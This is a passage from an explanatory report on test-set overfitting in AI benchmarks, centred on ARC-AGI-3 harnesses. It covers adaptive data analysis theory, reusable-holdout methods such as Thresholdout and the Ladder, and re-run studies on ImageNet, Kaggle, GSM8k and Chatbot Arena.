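The bound then fails because there are many more possible harnesses than the developer actually runs. If each of 25 games ends in a win or a loss, a harness can get any of 26 total scores, from 0 to 25 wins. When the developer designs each harness after seeing the earlier scores, there are up to 26 possible second harnesses and up to 676 possible third ones. Mania and colleagues give the general count as (n + 1)^(k−1) possibilities in round k. A guarantee has to cover all of them because nobody knows beforehand which ones the scores will lead to. Replacing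 k with this count in the formula for ε turns log k into roughly k log n. Ignoring the log n factor, the margin now grows like √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n).

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) was among the first papers to study this problem in general form. In its model, an analyst asks for the average of some quantity over a sample and uses the answer to choose the next question. The sample needed to answer m questions accurately grows only with the logarithm of m if the analyst fixes them all in advance, but it can grow in proportion to m if the questions depend on earlier answers and the analyst receives exact averages. Dwork and colleagues point out that a single adaptive step is enough to cause this faster growth.

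Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack in which the error does grow like √(k/n). A competitor has to predict hidden yes-or-no labels and learns only the total score of each submission. The competitor submits k random lists of guesses, keeps those that get at least half the labels right, and then submits their majority vote.

A small version with games shows how this works. Imagine 25 public games that each begin with two doors. One door wins and the other loses, and nothing on the screen reveals which is which. A developer writes 200 arbitrary rules for choosing a door, such as adding up the colour numbers on the opening screen, multiplying by seven and going left if the third digit is even. None of the rules names a game, and each would win half the time on new games. The developer then does the following:

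1. Run every rule on the 25 games and write down only its total number of wins.
2. Discard the rules with 12 wins or fewer.
3. Build a harness that takes the door chosen by most of the remaining rules.

About 100 rules survive, with an average of 14.5 wins, or 58%. So on any given public game, a surviving rule picks the winning door with a probability of 58%. This is a weak advantage, but voting strengthens it. For example, suppose there are only five games and three surviving rules, which win games 1, 2 and 3, games 1, 4 and 5, and games 2, 3 and 4. Each rule wins three games, but their majority vote wins four. With 100 surviving rules and 25 games, the vote is right about 95% of the time. The expected win rates on the public games are:

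| Random rules tried | Best single rule | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 65% |
| 50 | 72% | 79% |
| 100 | 75% | 88% |
| 200 | 77% | 95% |

On new games, every entry in this table would be 50%. As the number of rules increases from 10 to 200, the best single rule's score rises by 12 points and the vote's score rises by 30. With 200 rules, the vote's score exceeds its true win rate by 45 points on average. The formula for a fixed list of 201 harnesses gives a margin of only 42 points, which should hold 95% of the time.

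The attack matters because the developer recovered nearly all the winning doors from total scores alone, without looking at any individual game. The danger is not that developers will copy it, since a reviewer would be suspicious of a harness made of a hundred pointless rules.

A larger test makes the attack much less effective. The calculation used for the doors gives the vote about 61% on 4,000 labels after 1,000 random submissions, compared with 95% on 25 games after only 200. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard that used 4,000 labels and held out another 8,000. The final submission scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but no better than chance on the held-out labels. Their remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that reveals a new score only if it clearly beats the competitor's previous best.

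### Games that nobody drew at random

These calculations treat the public games as a random sample. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which each data point is drawn independently from one distribution and the analyst wants to know the average over that distribution.

ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, so the 17 to 18 points for the best of 100 variants estimate the drop only on new games like the public ones. The drop on the hidden games could be larger if the harness's rules don't carry over to them. If the hidden games are easier, the drop could be smaller, or the score could even rise.

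Xu and colleagues tested how much a milder departure from random sampling matters. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, and tasks from the same project may resemble each other. Allowing for this changed the correction for the top score from 1.12 points to 1.20 with one method and 1.16 with another. Other benchmarks could be more sensitive, and the test doesn't cover cases where the organisers choose hidden tasks that differ from the public ones.

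### Developers who see more than scores

In the theory, the analyst learns about the data only through averages, but harness developers also see the games and the agent's logs. A total score on 25 win-or-lose games has only 26 possible values, so it carries less than five bits of information, while the log of a successful run can contain the full solution to a game.

A developer can therefore overfit by more than √(k/n). For example, the foundation's replay harness needed only recorded moves, with no trial and error. AI systems that revise harnesses can also take details from transcripts, and Wang and colleagues found many edits that recorded facts about particular tasks. A bound that covers this kind of development has to limit all the information that passes from the test data into the harness. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) takes this approach.

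But looking at the games can also keep a developer from being misled by lucky scores. After OpenAI's researchers had examined some of the attempts, they had good reason to expect that keeping the model's reasoning between moves would help, regardless of the next score. Someone who sees only scores has no such reason to prefer one change over another and is more likely to keep a useless change that scored well by chance.

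### Developers who aren't trying to overfit

Few developers would use a test set as destructively as the attacker with the random rules. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, tried to model more ordinary behaviour mathematically. They represent an analyst's knowledge as a state that changes with every new result and determines the next question.

One type of analyst, which Zrnic and Hardt call progressive, gives more weight to recent results, multiplying the influence of older knowledge by a factor λ in every round. If λ is 0.5, a result has less than a thousandth of its original influence after ten rounds. They prove that for any fixed λ below 1, the error over t rounds grows no faster than √(log t / n), as it does for a list fixed in advance. As λ approaches 1, the analyst forgets more slowly, and the bound rises towards √(t/n).

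The other type of analyst, called conservative, relies mainly on early results and reacts less and less to new ones, so further rounds eventually add little overfitting. The guarantee for this type requires the organiser to add random noise to the scores, which does not happen when developers run public games themselves.

Harness developers may not forget in the way the progressive type requires. Zrnic and Hardt also prove that looking only at the last few questions and answers does not protect an analyst in general, since new questions can carry information about old results. A harness can carry such information too, because a memory rule added in round three stays in the code and affects every later run, even if the developer has forgotten the score that led to it. The conservative type may be a better match, because developers often settle the main design early and then make smaller changes.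 Nobody has measured how closely harness developers fit either type.

There are other reasons to expect less harm than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt note that people who use a test set only to check whether a new version clearly beats the previous best behave much like their Ladder. They learn little from the versions they reject, whereas the attack combines information from many mediocre ones. Guessing is also a poorer way to find the correct answers when each question has more than two options, because random guesses are right less often. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) examines how this changes the possible bias. An ARC-AGI-3 level usually takes a long series of correct moves, so random play would rarely finish one.

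Repeated selection also somewhat limits how much it inflates scores. If a harness became the current best partly through luck, the next candidate has to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang found that, when their models kept using the same test items, the measured gains from changes accepted after the first successful one were inflated less than a calculation for fresh items would predict. However, a lucky harness's inflated score may also prevent a better harness from replacing it.

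Ordinary selection on a small test set can still inflate scores a great deal. In Hu and Tang's main study, Qwen models rewrote the instructions they used to classify questions, sort banking requests and solve maths problems. In each of 20 rounds, they proposed four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. They learned from mistakes on a separate set of examples, so the test items were used only for selection. The final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen items when the test set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

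An average over 25 games with a standard deviation of 35 points is about as precise as a score on 40 to 50 yes-or-no questions. That falls between two settings in Hu and Tang's study, where inflation after the later rounds averaged 13.6 points with 16 test items and 7.2 points with 64. The study tested short instructions rather than harnesses, so these figures are only a rough guide to what selection might add on ARC-AGI-3. The instructions also produced real improvements, even though their scores were inflated. On the question-classification task, the smaller Qwen model's instructions raised its accuracy on unseen items by 13.7 points when it selected them with 16 test items, and by 24.2 points when it used 256.

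## Can hidden games be used repeatedly without wearing out?

Hidden games are a good check on a harness because nobody has fitted the harness to them, but every score a developer receives on them weakens this advantage a little. A developer who submits ten versions and keeps the one with the highest hidden score has begun to fit the harness to the hidden games without seeing them. The ARC contests had this problem before ARC-AGI-3 existed. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

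Using new games for every check would solve the problem, but good games are expensive to make. The ARC Prize Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 paid participants, and the finished benchmark has 135 games. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reuse hidden data safely by limiting what each answer reveals.

### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a "reusable holdout", which they also presented in *Science*. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can query the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For a harness, the public games would be the training data and the hidden games would be the holdout.

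The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. Each time the analyst asks for an average, such as a harness's mean score, the algorithm does the following:

1. If the budget has run out, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the average on the training data and on the holdout.
3. Add random noise to T, and compare the gap between the two averages with this noisy threshold.
4. If the gap is within the threshold, return the training average. The budget stays the same.
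5. If the gap is larger, return the holdout average with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.

In step 4, the analyst receives a number already available from the training data and learns only that the holdout roughly agrees with it. The algorithm reveals more only when the analyst has overfitted, and the budget limits how often this can happen. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted ones grows more slowly than the square of that size.

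### What the noise is for

A rule that affects only one of 55 hidden games can change the hidden average by at most 1.8 points (100/55). If the organiser returns exact averages, a developer can see whether the rule works in that game and keep or drop it accordingly. Adding a few points of random noise to the averages would hide this effect, while a change that helps in most games would still show up.

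Differential privacy makes this idea precise. Computer scientists developed it to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one item in the data never changes the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, replacing one item can make an output at most about 11% more likely.

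The same property limits overfitting. A developer overfits by making choices that depend on peculiarities of the hidden games. If swapping any one of those games for another would have left the replies almost as likely, the developer's choices cannot depend much on any single game. This holds however the developer analyses the replies, because further processing cannot weaken the guarantee.

The protection weakens as private answers accumulate, because their ε values add up, so Thresholdout needs a budget, B. With n items in the holdout, Thresholdout's total ε is at most 2B/(σn), regardless of how many questions the analyst asks.

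Dwork and colleagues tested the method on data whose attributes were unrelated to the labels. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set into a classifier. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50% on these data, but the measured accuracy was over 63% on both the training set and the ordinary holdout. The holdout result was too high because the analyst had also used the holdout to choose the attributes.

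When the analyst used Thresholdout with a threshold of 4 percentage points, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers made 20 of the attributes weakly related to the label. The noise did not prevent the analyst from using these real patterns to find a good classifier, at least with 10,000 records in the holdout.

### A toy example with 55 hidden games

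Suppose the foundation used Thresholdout to control access to its 55 semi-private games, with the 25 public games as training data. It sets the threshold to 10 points, σ to 1 point and the budget to 2. A developer submits five versions of a harness, with these invented results:

| Version | Public average | Hidden average | Gap | Noisy threshold | Reply | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
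| 1 | 44 | 41 | 3 | 12 | 44 | 2 |
| 2 | 52 | 45 | 7 | 9 | 52 | 2 |
| 3 | 61 | 46 | 15 | 13 | 47 | 1 |
| 4 | 58 | 49 | 9 | 8 | 48 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 10 | – | none | 0 |

The developer sees only the public averages and the replies. After version 2, the developer knows that the public score is roughly right but not that the hidden average is 7 points lower. The reply to version 3 is a useful warning, because the public score rose by 9 points while the hidden score barely moved. Version 4 uses up the budget only because the noise happened to lower the threshold to 8, so the developer gets no reply for version 5.

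The example offers almost no formal protection. Its ε is 2 × 2/(0.01 × 55), or about 7.3, so swapping one hidden game could make some sets of replies up to about 1,400 times likelier. The proof by Dwork and colleagues requires an ε of at most 0.1 to keep errors within 10 points. With 55 games and a budget of 2, σ would have to be about 73 points to meet that limit, and that much noise would hide the scores.

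Their full theorem requires about 2.8 million hidden games for 100 questions, a budget of 2 and a 95% chance that every answer is within 10 points. This requirement is very conservative, and the researchers used less demanding settings in their own experiment. But one record among 10,000 can change an average by only 0.01 points, so far less noise is enough to hide that record's effect.

The later paper *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) doesn't help at this scale either. Its error bound for Thresholdout is always at least T/√β, where T is the threshold and β is the accepted chance of failure. With a threshold of 10 points and a β of 5%, the bound is at least about 45 points, however many games there are.

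Another problem with ARC-AGI-3 is that its public and hidden games differ in difficulty. If every harness scored 15 points higher on the hidden games, the gap between the two scores would exceed the threshold for most versions, and the budget would soon run out even if nobody had overfitted. The organiser could avoid this by counting only cases where the public score is higher, or by adding 15 points to the public average before comparing. Dwork and colleagues allow both changes, but they still assume that the holdout is a random sample, whereas the foundation chose its hidden games deliberately.

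### The Ladder

A leaderboard only has to show each team's best result so far, so it needs less information than Thresholdout provides. In the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard method, the organiser sets a margin η. If a new submission beats the team's displayed score by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the displayed score stays the same.

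If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is η, the displayed score can rise only about 1/η times. With a margin of 0.1, it can rise about ten times, even if the team makes a thousand submissions. All the other replies repeat the old score. This leaves relatively few possible sequences of replies, so a statistical guarantee can cover all of them.

This also explains why the Ladder resists the earlier attack with random rules for choosing doors. The attacker needed to know which of the 200 rules had done better than average, which was about 100 of them. If the leaderboard announced only new records, about six of 200 equally good rules would set one on average, and even fewer would if each record had to beat the last by a margin. A majority vote of six rules is a much weaker attack than a vote of 100. When Blum and Hardt simulated an attack adapted to the Ladder, the displayed score was only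 slightly too high.

A small margin lets through more information, and a large one makes the scores coarse. With the best compromise, Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed score differs from the true score of the best submission so far by at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test items. The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, whereas with exact scores the worst-case error grows with its square root.

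However, the formula is of no use for 55 games. With 100 submissions, log(kn) is ln(5,500), or about 8.6. Dividing by 55 and taking the cube root gives 0.54, so the error could be 54 points even before multiplying by the constant. The full bound, with the most favourable margin, gives about 90 points at 95% confidence. Even without the constant, the organiser would need about 14,000 games to bring the formula's result down to 10 points.

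Blum and Hardt also prove a limit on how much a better algorithm could improve on this. In the worst case, any method's error is at least a constant times √(log k / n), even if the competitor fixes all the submissions in advance. For n = 55 games and k = 100 submissions, √(log k / n) is 0.29.

The Ladder may still be useful even where its guarantee isn't. Blum and Hardt describe a version without a preset margin, in which a new submission has to beat the previous best by more than one standard error of their difference. If scores on the hidden games vary as much as Claude Opus 4.8's did on the public ones, two harnesses whose game scores have a correlation of 0.46 would have to differ by about 5 points, and two with a correlation of 0.9 by about 2 points. This would screen out many lucky results, but a team with a real one-point improvement would see no change in its reported score.

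Blum and Hardt also applied this version to 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, in which entrants predicted the quality of photographs. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's own method. The contest had seen little overfitting, so this shows that the Ladder does little harm when overfitting is rare, but not how well it prevents overfitting.

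### Limits on any method

Protection for a reused holdout has limits. Hardt and Ullman (2014) and Steinke and Ullman (2015) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient method can use n data points to accurately answer many more than n² questions if each question may depend on earlier answers. Dwork and colleagues explain that the result concerns an adversary who knows the distribution the data came from. It describes what happens as n grows and does not mean that 55 games are safe for 55² questions. Thresholdout and the Ladder avoid this limit by solving an easier problem. Thresholdout gives a separate answer only when the analyst has overfitted, and the Ladder does so only when a submission clearly improves on the best one so far.

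Even with 55 hidden games, an organiser can get some guarantee by giving developers very coarse answers. SparseValidate, another method from Dwork and colleagues, returns only pass or fail and stops after a set number of failures. Suppose a developer can submit ten versions, one after another, and the organiser stops after two failures. Counting the possible sequences of replies shows that there is a 95% chance that every version's average on the hidden games is within 28 points of its true score. If the ten versions were fixed in advance, the margin would be 23 points. Letting the developer react to the replies adds only 5 points, but even a 23-point margin is too wide for comparing similar harnesses.

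### Why the public games stay exposed

None of these methods protects the public games, because they work only if the organiser controls every answer computed from the data, and developers have their own copies of the public games. Thresholdout is designed for an analyst with full access to the training data, which here are the public games, so it does not stop a harness from fitting them.

Developers could follow the Ladder's rule voluntarily, but they would still have seen the exact scores and the logs, and nobody else could verify that they had kept to it.

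### How ARC Prize limits access

For its official leaderboard, ARC Prize limits who can have a system tested and how often. It does not use Thresholdout or the Ladder. In its testing policy, it tells companies that its evaluations are not a tool for iterative development and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. It reports a single run for each test instead of an average, and it caps the cost of each run on the semi-private games at $10,000.

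These limits keep the number of scores low, but a company can still receive several because the foundation often tests a model at more than one level of reasoning effort. Running each test only once makes the score less precise. If the variation between runs that Lehmann and Vahdati found carried over to 55 games, the score would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. This variation hides small differences from the developer, but nobody has calibrated it to provide privacy.

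Thresholdout and the Ladder rely on the organiser releasing only scores, but tests of commercial models send the games themselves to outside servers. To limit leakage, ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain the data, signs confidentiality agreements where they apply, and turns off web search during tests. It also plans a new version of the benchmark about every year, so that new tasks replace those whose exposure has built up.

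In a 2025 preview contest, ARC Prize also screened agents before running them on the three games it had hidden for final scoring. It reserved the right to refuse any agent it believed was overfitted to the public games. This kept some unpromising agents from wearing out the hidden games, but implicit tuning is hard to spot through such screening.

### Daily feedback on Kaggle

The ARC-AGI-3 prize competition gives developers much more feedback. According to ARC Prize's starter guide, each submission counts toward a team's daily limit, Kaggle runs the agent on the hidden games, and a score appears on the leaderboard. The competition accepted entries from March 25 to November 2, 2026, so even one submission a day would have given a team more than 200 scores.

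Kaggle protects the final result by dividing the hidden data. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) reports that the contest uses all 110 hidden games but the public leaderboard uses only half of them. Such contests normally use the other part for the final ranking. In the sister contest for ARC-AGI-2, for example, semi-private tasks determine the standings during the competition, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page says that scores on the private tasks decide the winners. Teams can therefore wear out the leaderboard set without affecting the set kept for the final ranking. The games are also less likely to leak than in tests of commercial models, because agents run on Kaggle without internet access.

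*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes in unusual detail how an entrant used this feedback. Banwait's agent, Sarbloh, started with hidden scores between 0.00 and 0.27. After successive changes, its best score rose to 5.14, 5.65, 6.06, 10.98 and then 16.53. The paper also reports failed experiments that scored lower. Banwait credits the rise from 5.14 to 5.65 to a single change that let the agent make moves directly from the code it was writing.

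That rise is 0.51 points. With 55 games, finishing the last level of one more six-level game at human efficiency adds 0.52 points, so one lucky level could account for the whole rise. The later rises of about 5 points are harder to explain this way. If a Ladder with a margin of 2 points had processed the scores in this order, starting from 0.27, it would have displayed 0, 6, 6, 6, 10 and 16. Banwait would still have seen the large improvements, but not the two small ones.

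Limiting each team's submissions also doesn't limit what the teams learn together. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. In the 2026 contest, the winners of the first milestone prize published their code mid-competition, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) encouraged newcomers to copy one of these entries and improve it. A newcomer who does so inherits design choices that the earlier team may have made in response to hidden scores. One Ladder per team would not prevent this. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter alternative, with one Ladder for each leaderboard rank, shared by all teams.

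### What other benchmarks do

No well-known AI benchmark appears to have used Thresholdout in 2025 or 2026. Organisers usually limit how often teams can submit and keep a second hidden set. For example, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a contest for coding agents in which a team can submit once a day and sees its score on 58 hidden tasks. An unchanged agent's score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. A team that submitted the same agent every day for 30 days could therefore expect its best score to be about 3 tasks, or 5 percentage points, above its average.

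*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes a leaderboard where AI agents work on open mathematical problems under a rule similar to the Ladder. A submission takes first place only if it beats the current best by a minimum amount, which the organisers set separately for each problem. The minimum is meant to exclude trivial changes and rounding errors. It doesn't need to guard against overfitting, as the Ladder does, because a better mathematical construction is better whether or not its author has seen earlier scores.

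AI may also make it easier to replace hidden games than to protect them. For *Continual-ARC* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 used the foundation's game engine to write 28 new games, each designed to differ from the 25 public games. The researchers kept 25 of the new games, 15 for a public series and 10 as a holdout. To check the difficulty, they used Moonshot AI's model Kimi, which solved 28% of the levels in both the new games and the foundation's public games. When they repeated the check through Moonshot's own servers, Kimi solved 27% of the levels in the new games and 33% in the public ones, a difference of about one standard error. Making new games was therefore easier than establishing that they were exactly as hard as the old ones.

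## What happened when older leaderboards were re-run on fresh data?

Theory describes how badly developers could overfit. To measure how much they actually do, researchers have taken systems from leaderboards that people had competed on for years and tested them on new data. They mostly found little overfitting. The exceptions tended to involve small test sets or systems that had been trained on the test material.

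### New photographs for two image benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, commonly tuning their models' settings to the test scores.

The team repeated the original procedures as closely as it could. For CIFAR-10, it took 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the originals and matched the mix of keywords within each class. Two of the researchers labelled the pictures, following the original instructions. For ImageNet, the team collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in the same period as the originals. It paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object, then chose 10,000 of those photographs.

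Every model did worse on the new images:

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, older method without a deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early deep network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

The best ImageNet model's drop in accuracy equaled about five years of progress, but the rankings barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and AlexNet stayed 64th on ImageNet. The top ImageNet model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated the two on the original test.

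### Three parts of a drop

Recht and colleagues split the difference between an old and a new score into three parts. Let S be the original test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the wider populations of images that they came from. If A is a model's accuracy, then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning to the original test images has inflated the score. It also includes the luck of the original draw, which is tiny for thousands of images but not for 25 games. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images come from a harder or easier population. The third is sampling error in the new test set. For example, suppose a model scores 83% on the old test and 72% on the new one, and would score 82% on all images of the old kind and 73% on all images of the new kind. The 11-point drop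 then consists of 1 point of adaptivity, 9 of distribution and 1 of sampling error.

Sampling error could not explain the observed drops, because a score on 10,000 images is accurate to within about one point. The other two gaps are harder to separate because nobody can measure A(D) or A(D′) directly, so Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models had come out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so they should have lost more if tuning had caused the drop. They lost less, with each point of progress on the original test corresponding to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

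The figure of 1.7 is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that is almost always right has few points to lose. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which each image's difficulty and each classifier's skill lie on a bell-curve scale. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, every classifier falls by the same distance on that scale. The CIFAR-10 results fit this well. On that scale, the best classifier and the old method without a deep network both fell by about 0.45 standard deviations. So the newer classifiers were not unusually robust, but years of extra tuning had not hurt them either.

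This comparison cannot detect every kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could have inflated all the scores by roughly the same amount, which would leave the rankings and the trend unchanged. To rule that out, they would have needed a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first, and neither benchmark had one.

They did find strong evidence for the distribution gap. For each photograph, they recorded what share of the workers had selected it as showing the right object. They then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates, using different rules:

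| Rule for choosing the new photographs | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shares estimated for the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accept any photograph with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the photographs with the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs, yet a detail of the selection rule moved the average score by 14 points.

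A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the first of these rules had matched the original images less closely than it seemed. Because the rule relied on a few workers' judgments, some photographs looked easier than they were, and choosing by this noisy measure made the new test harder than intended. Correcting for this accounted for all but 3.6 points of the 11.7-point average drop, so tuning can explain at most a small part of it. The same kind of mistake could affect anyone who writes new puzzle games and checks their difficulty with a few players or a single model.

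### Kaggle's second test set

Kaggle contests provide a second test set with the same distribution as the first, which Recht and colleagues lacked. Kaggle normally splits the test data at random between the public leaderboard and the private final ranking, so if a submission scores higher on the public part, the cause must be tuning or chance.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In 29 of these, the average difference between public and private accuracy was no more than about 2 points, and it was as likely to be negative as positive. The contest with the most submissions, 35,247, showed no sign of overfitting.

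The researchers also looked for subtler effects among the submissions with the highest public scores, because they had the most opportunity to benefit from tuning. In a contest about predicting insurance purchases, the top tenth of submissions scored about 1 point too high on the public data. In a speech recognition contest, the public scores were too low instead. A statistical test also found more large gaps than chance alone should produce, especially among the top submissions, but with hundreds of thousands of test items, it can detect differences too small to matter.

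Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps. In one, on recognising surfaces from a robot's sensors, the organisers confirmed that they had not split the data into comparable parts. Another had only 90 items in its public test set, and two had private test sets of 100 and 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treated these contests as outliers because noise or a faulty split could explain their gaps. They suggested 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

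Individual teams can still overfit in a healthy contest. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a 2014 Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, which drew almost 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth on the private data. A graph of the team's results shows a sharp peak on the public data that is absent on the private data. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, compares them with the private leaderboards because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

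A small private test set may also be too noisy to show whether a system has overfit. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a leaderboard for search systems with 5,793 public queries, where the organisers used 45 extra queries as a private check. The top public system would be expected to rank third or fourth on the private queries, depending on the measure. This could be a sign of overfitting, but the system's rank also varied much more between random samples of queries because the private set was so small.

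### New maths problems for language models

Unlike the image classifiers, language models can overfit because they saw the test questions and answers during training. Their training data comes from the internet, where many public benchmarks are also available. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in GSM8k, a popular set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. The team had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept them private.

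Learning from the difficulties with ImageNet, the researchers checked that the two sets were equally hard. They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they identified the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

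The results differed by model family:

| Models | Result on the new problems |
|---|---|
| Phi and Mistral families | Lower scores for almost every version and size |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families | The same pattern, but weaker |
| Gemini, GPT and Claude families, and Mistral Large | Little or no drop |

The largest drops were about 8 points. Models with a higher probability of generating the GSM8k problems word for word tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. A model could memorise some answers and still be able to do maths. The small model Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters.

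Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the leading models' good results. The models' developers may have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at maths that having seen the questions made little difference. They lean towards the second, because it seems unlikely that Mistral would have cleaned the data only for its largest model. They also found large drops among some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, and the developers of those models may have been pursuing the GSM8k score itself.

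*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested 34 models on reworded questions from several benchmarks. The rankings stayed largely the same, but the researchers concluded that the original scores may overestimate what the models can do. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on public test material. The model obtained strong leaderboard scores without any meaningful ability to generalise.

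### Choosing among private variants

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor to the website enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The votes produce a rating similar to those used in chess. Because visitors keep bringing new prompts, nobody can memorise the test. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could still choose among several models by their results. The website let them test variants privately, without publishing the results of those they decided not to release. The paper identified 27 variants that Meta had tested this way before it released Llama 4.

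To measure how much luck this adds, Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy received a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. They also simulated the benefit of testing many variants, which their paper gives as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

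LMArena, which runs the website, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the ratings of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error, and said that any company could test variants privately. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's rating would be marked as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release.

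Both sides are partly right about the identical copies. A 17-point difference is unsurprising given the margins of error, but a company can exploit such differences by keeping the better result. If the margins are 95% intervals, each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would look a little over 20 points better than it was. That is less than the simulations suggested, but more than the gap between many neighbours on the leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first public reply had skipped over the problem of choosing the best of many unpublished results.

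LMArena's defence is reasonable for a leaderboard that keeps collecting new votes, but it does not apply to ARC-AGI-3's public games. Running a chosen harness again on the same 25 games would remove the luck of a particular run, but the harness would still have the advantage of having been chosen because it suited those games.

Singh and colleagues also found that developers can fit a model to the leaderboard's general style. When the researchers raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to its own leaderboard. If it does apply, new prompts from the same visitors would not reveal the overfitting, just as hidden games may not reveal that a harness relies on a shortcut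 that works across the whole benchmark.

### Why the overfitting was often mild

Test sets with thousands of items only partly explain the results, because even with test sets that large, the worst-case error for thousands of adaptive submissions would be large. The similarity between models that Mania and colleagues measured on ImageNet is another part of the explanation. They also found it on CIFAR-10, both among models with randomly chosen settings and among automatically generated network designs.

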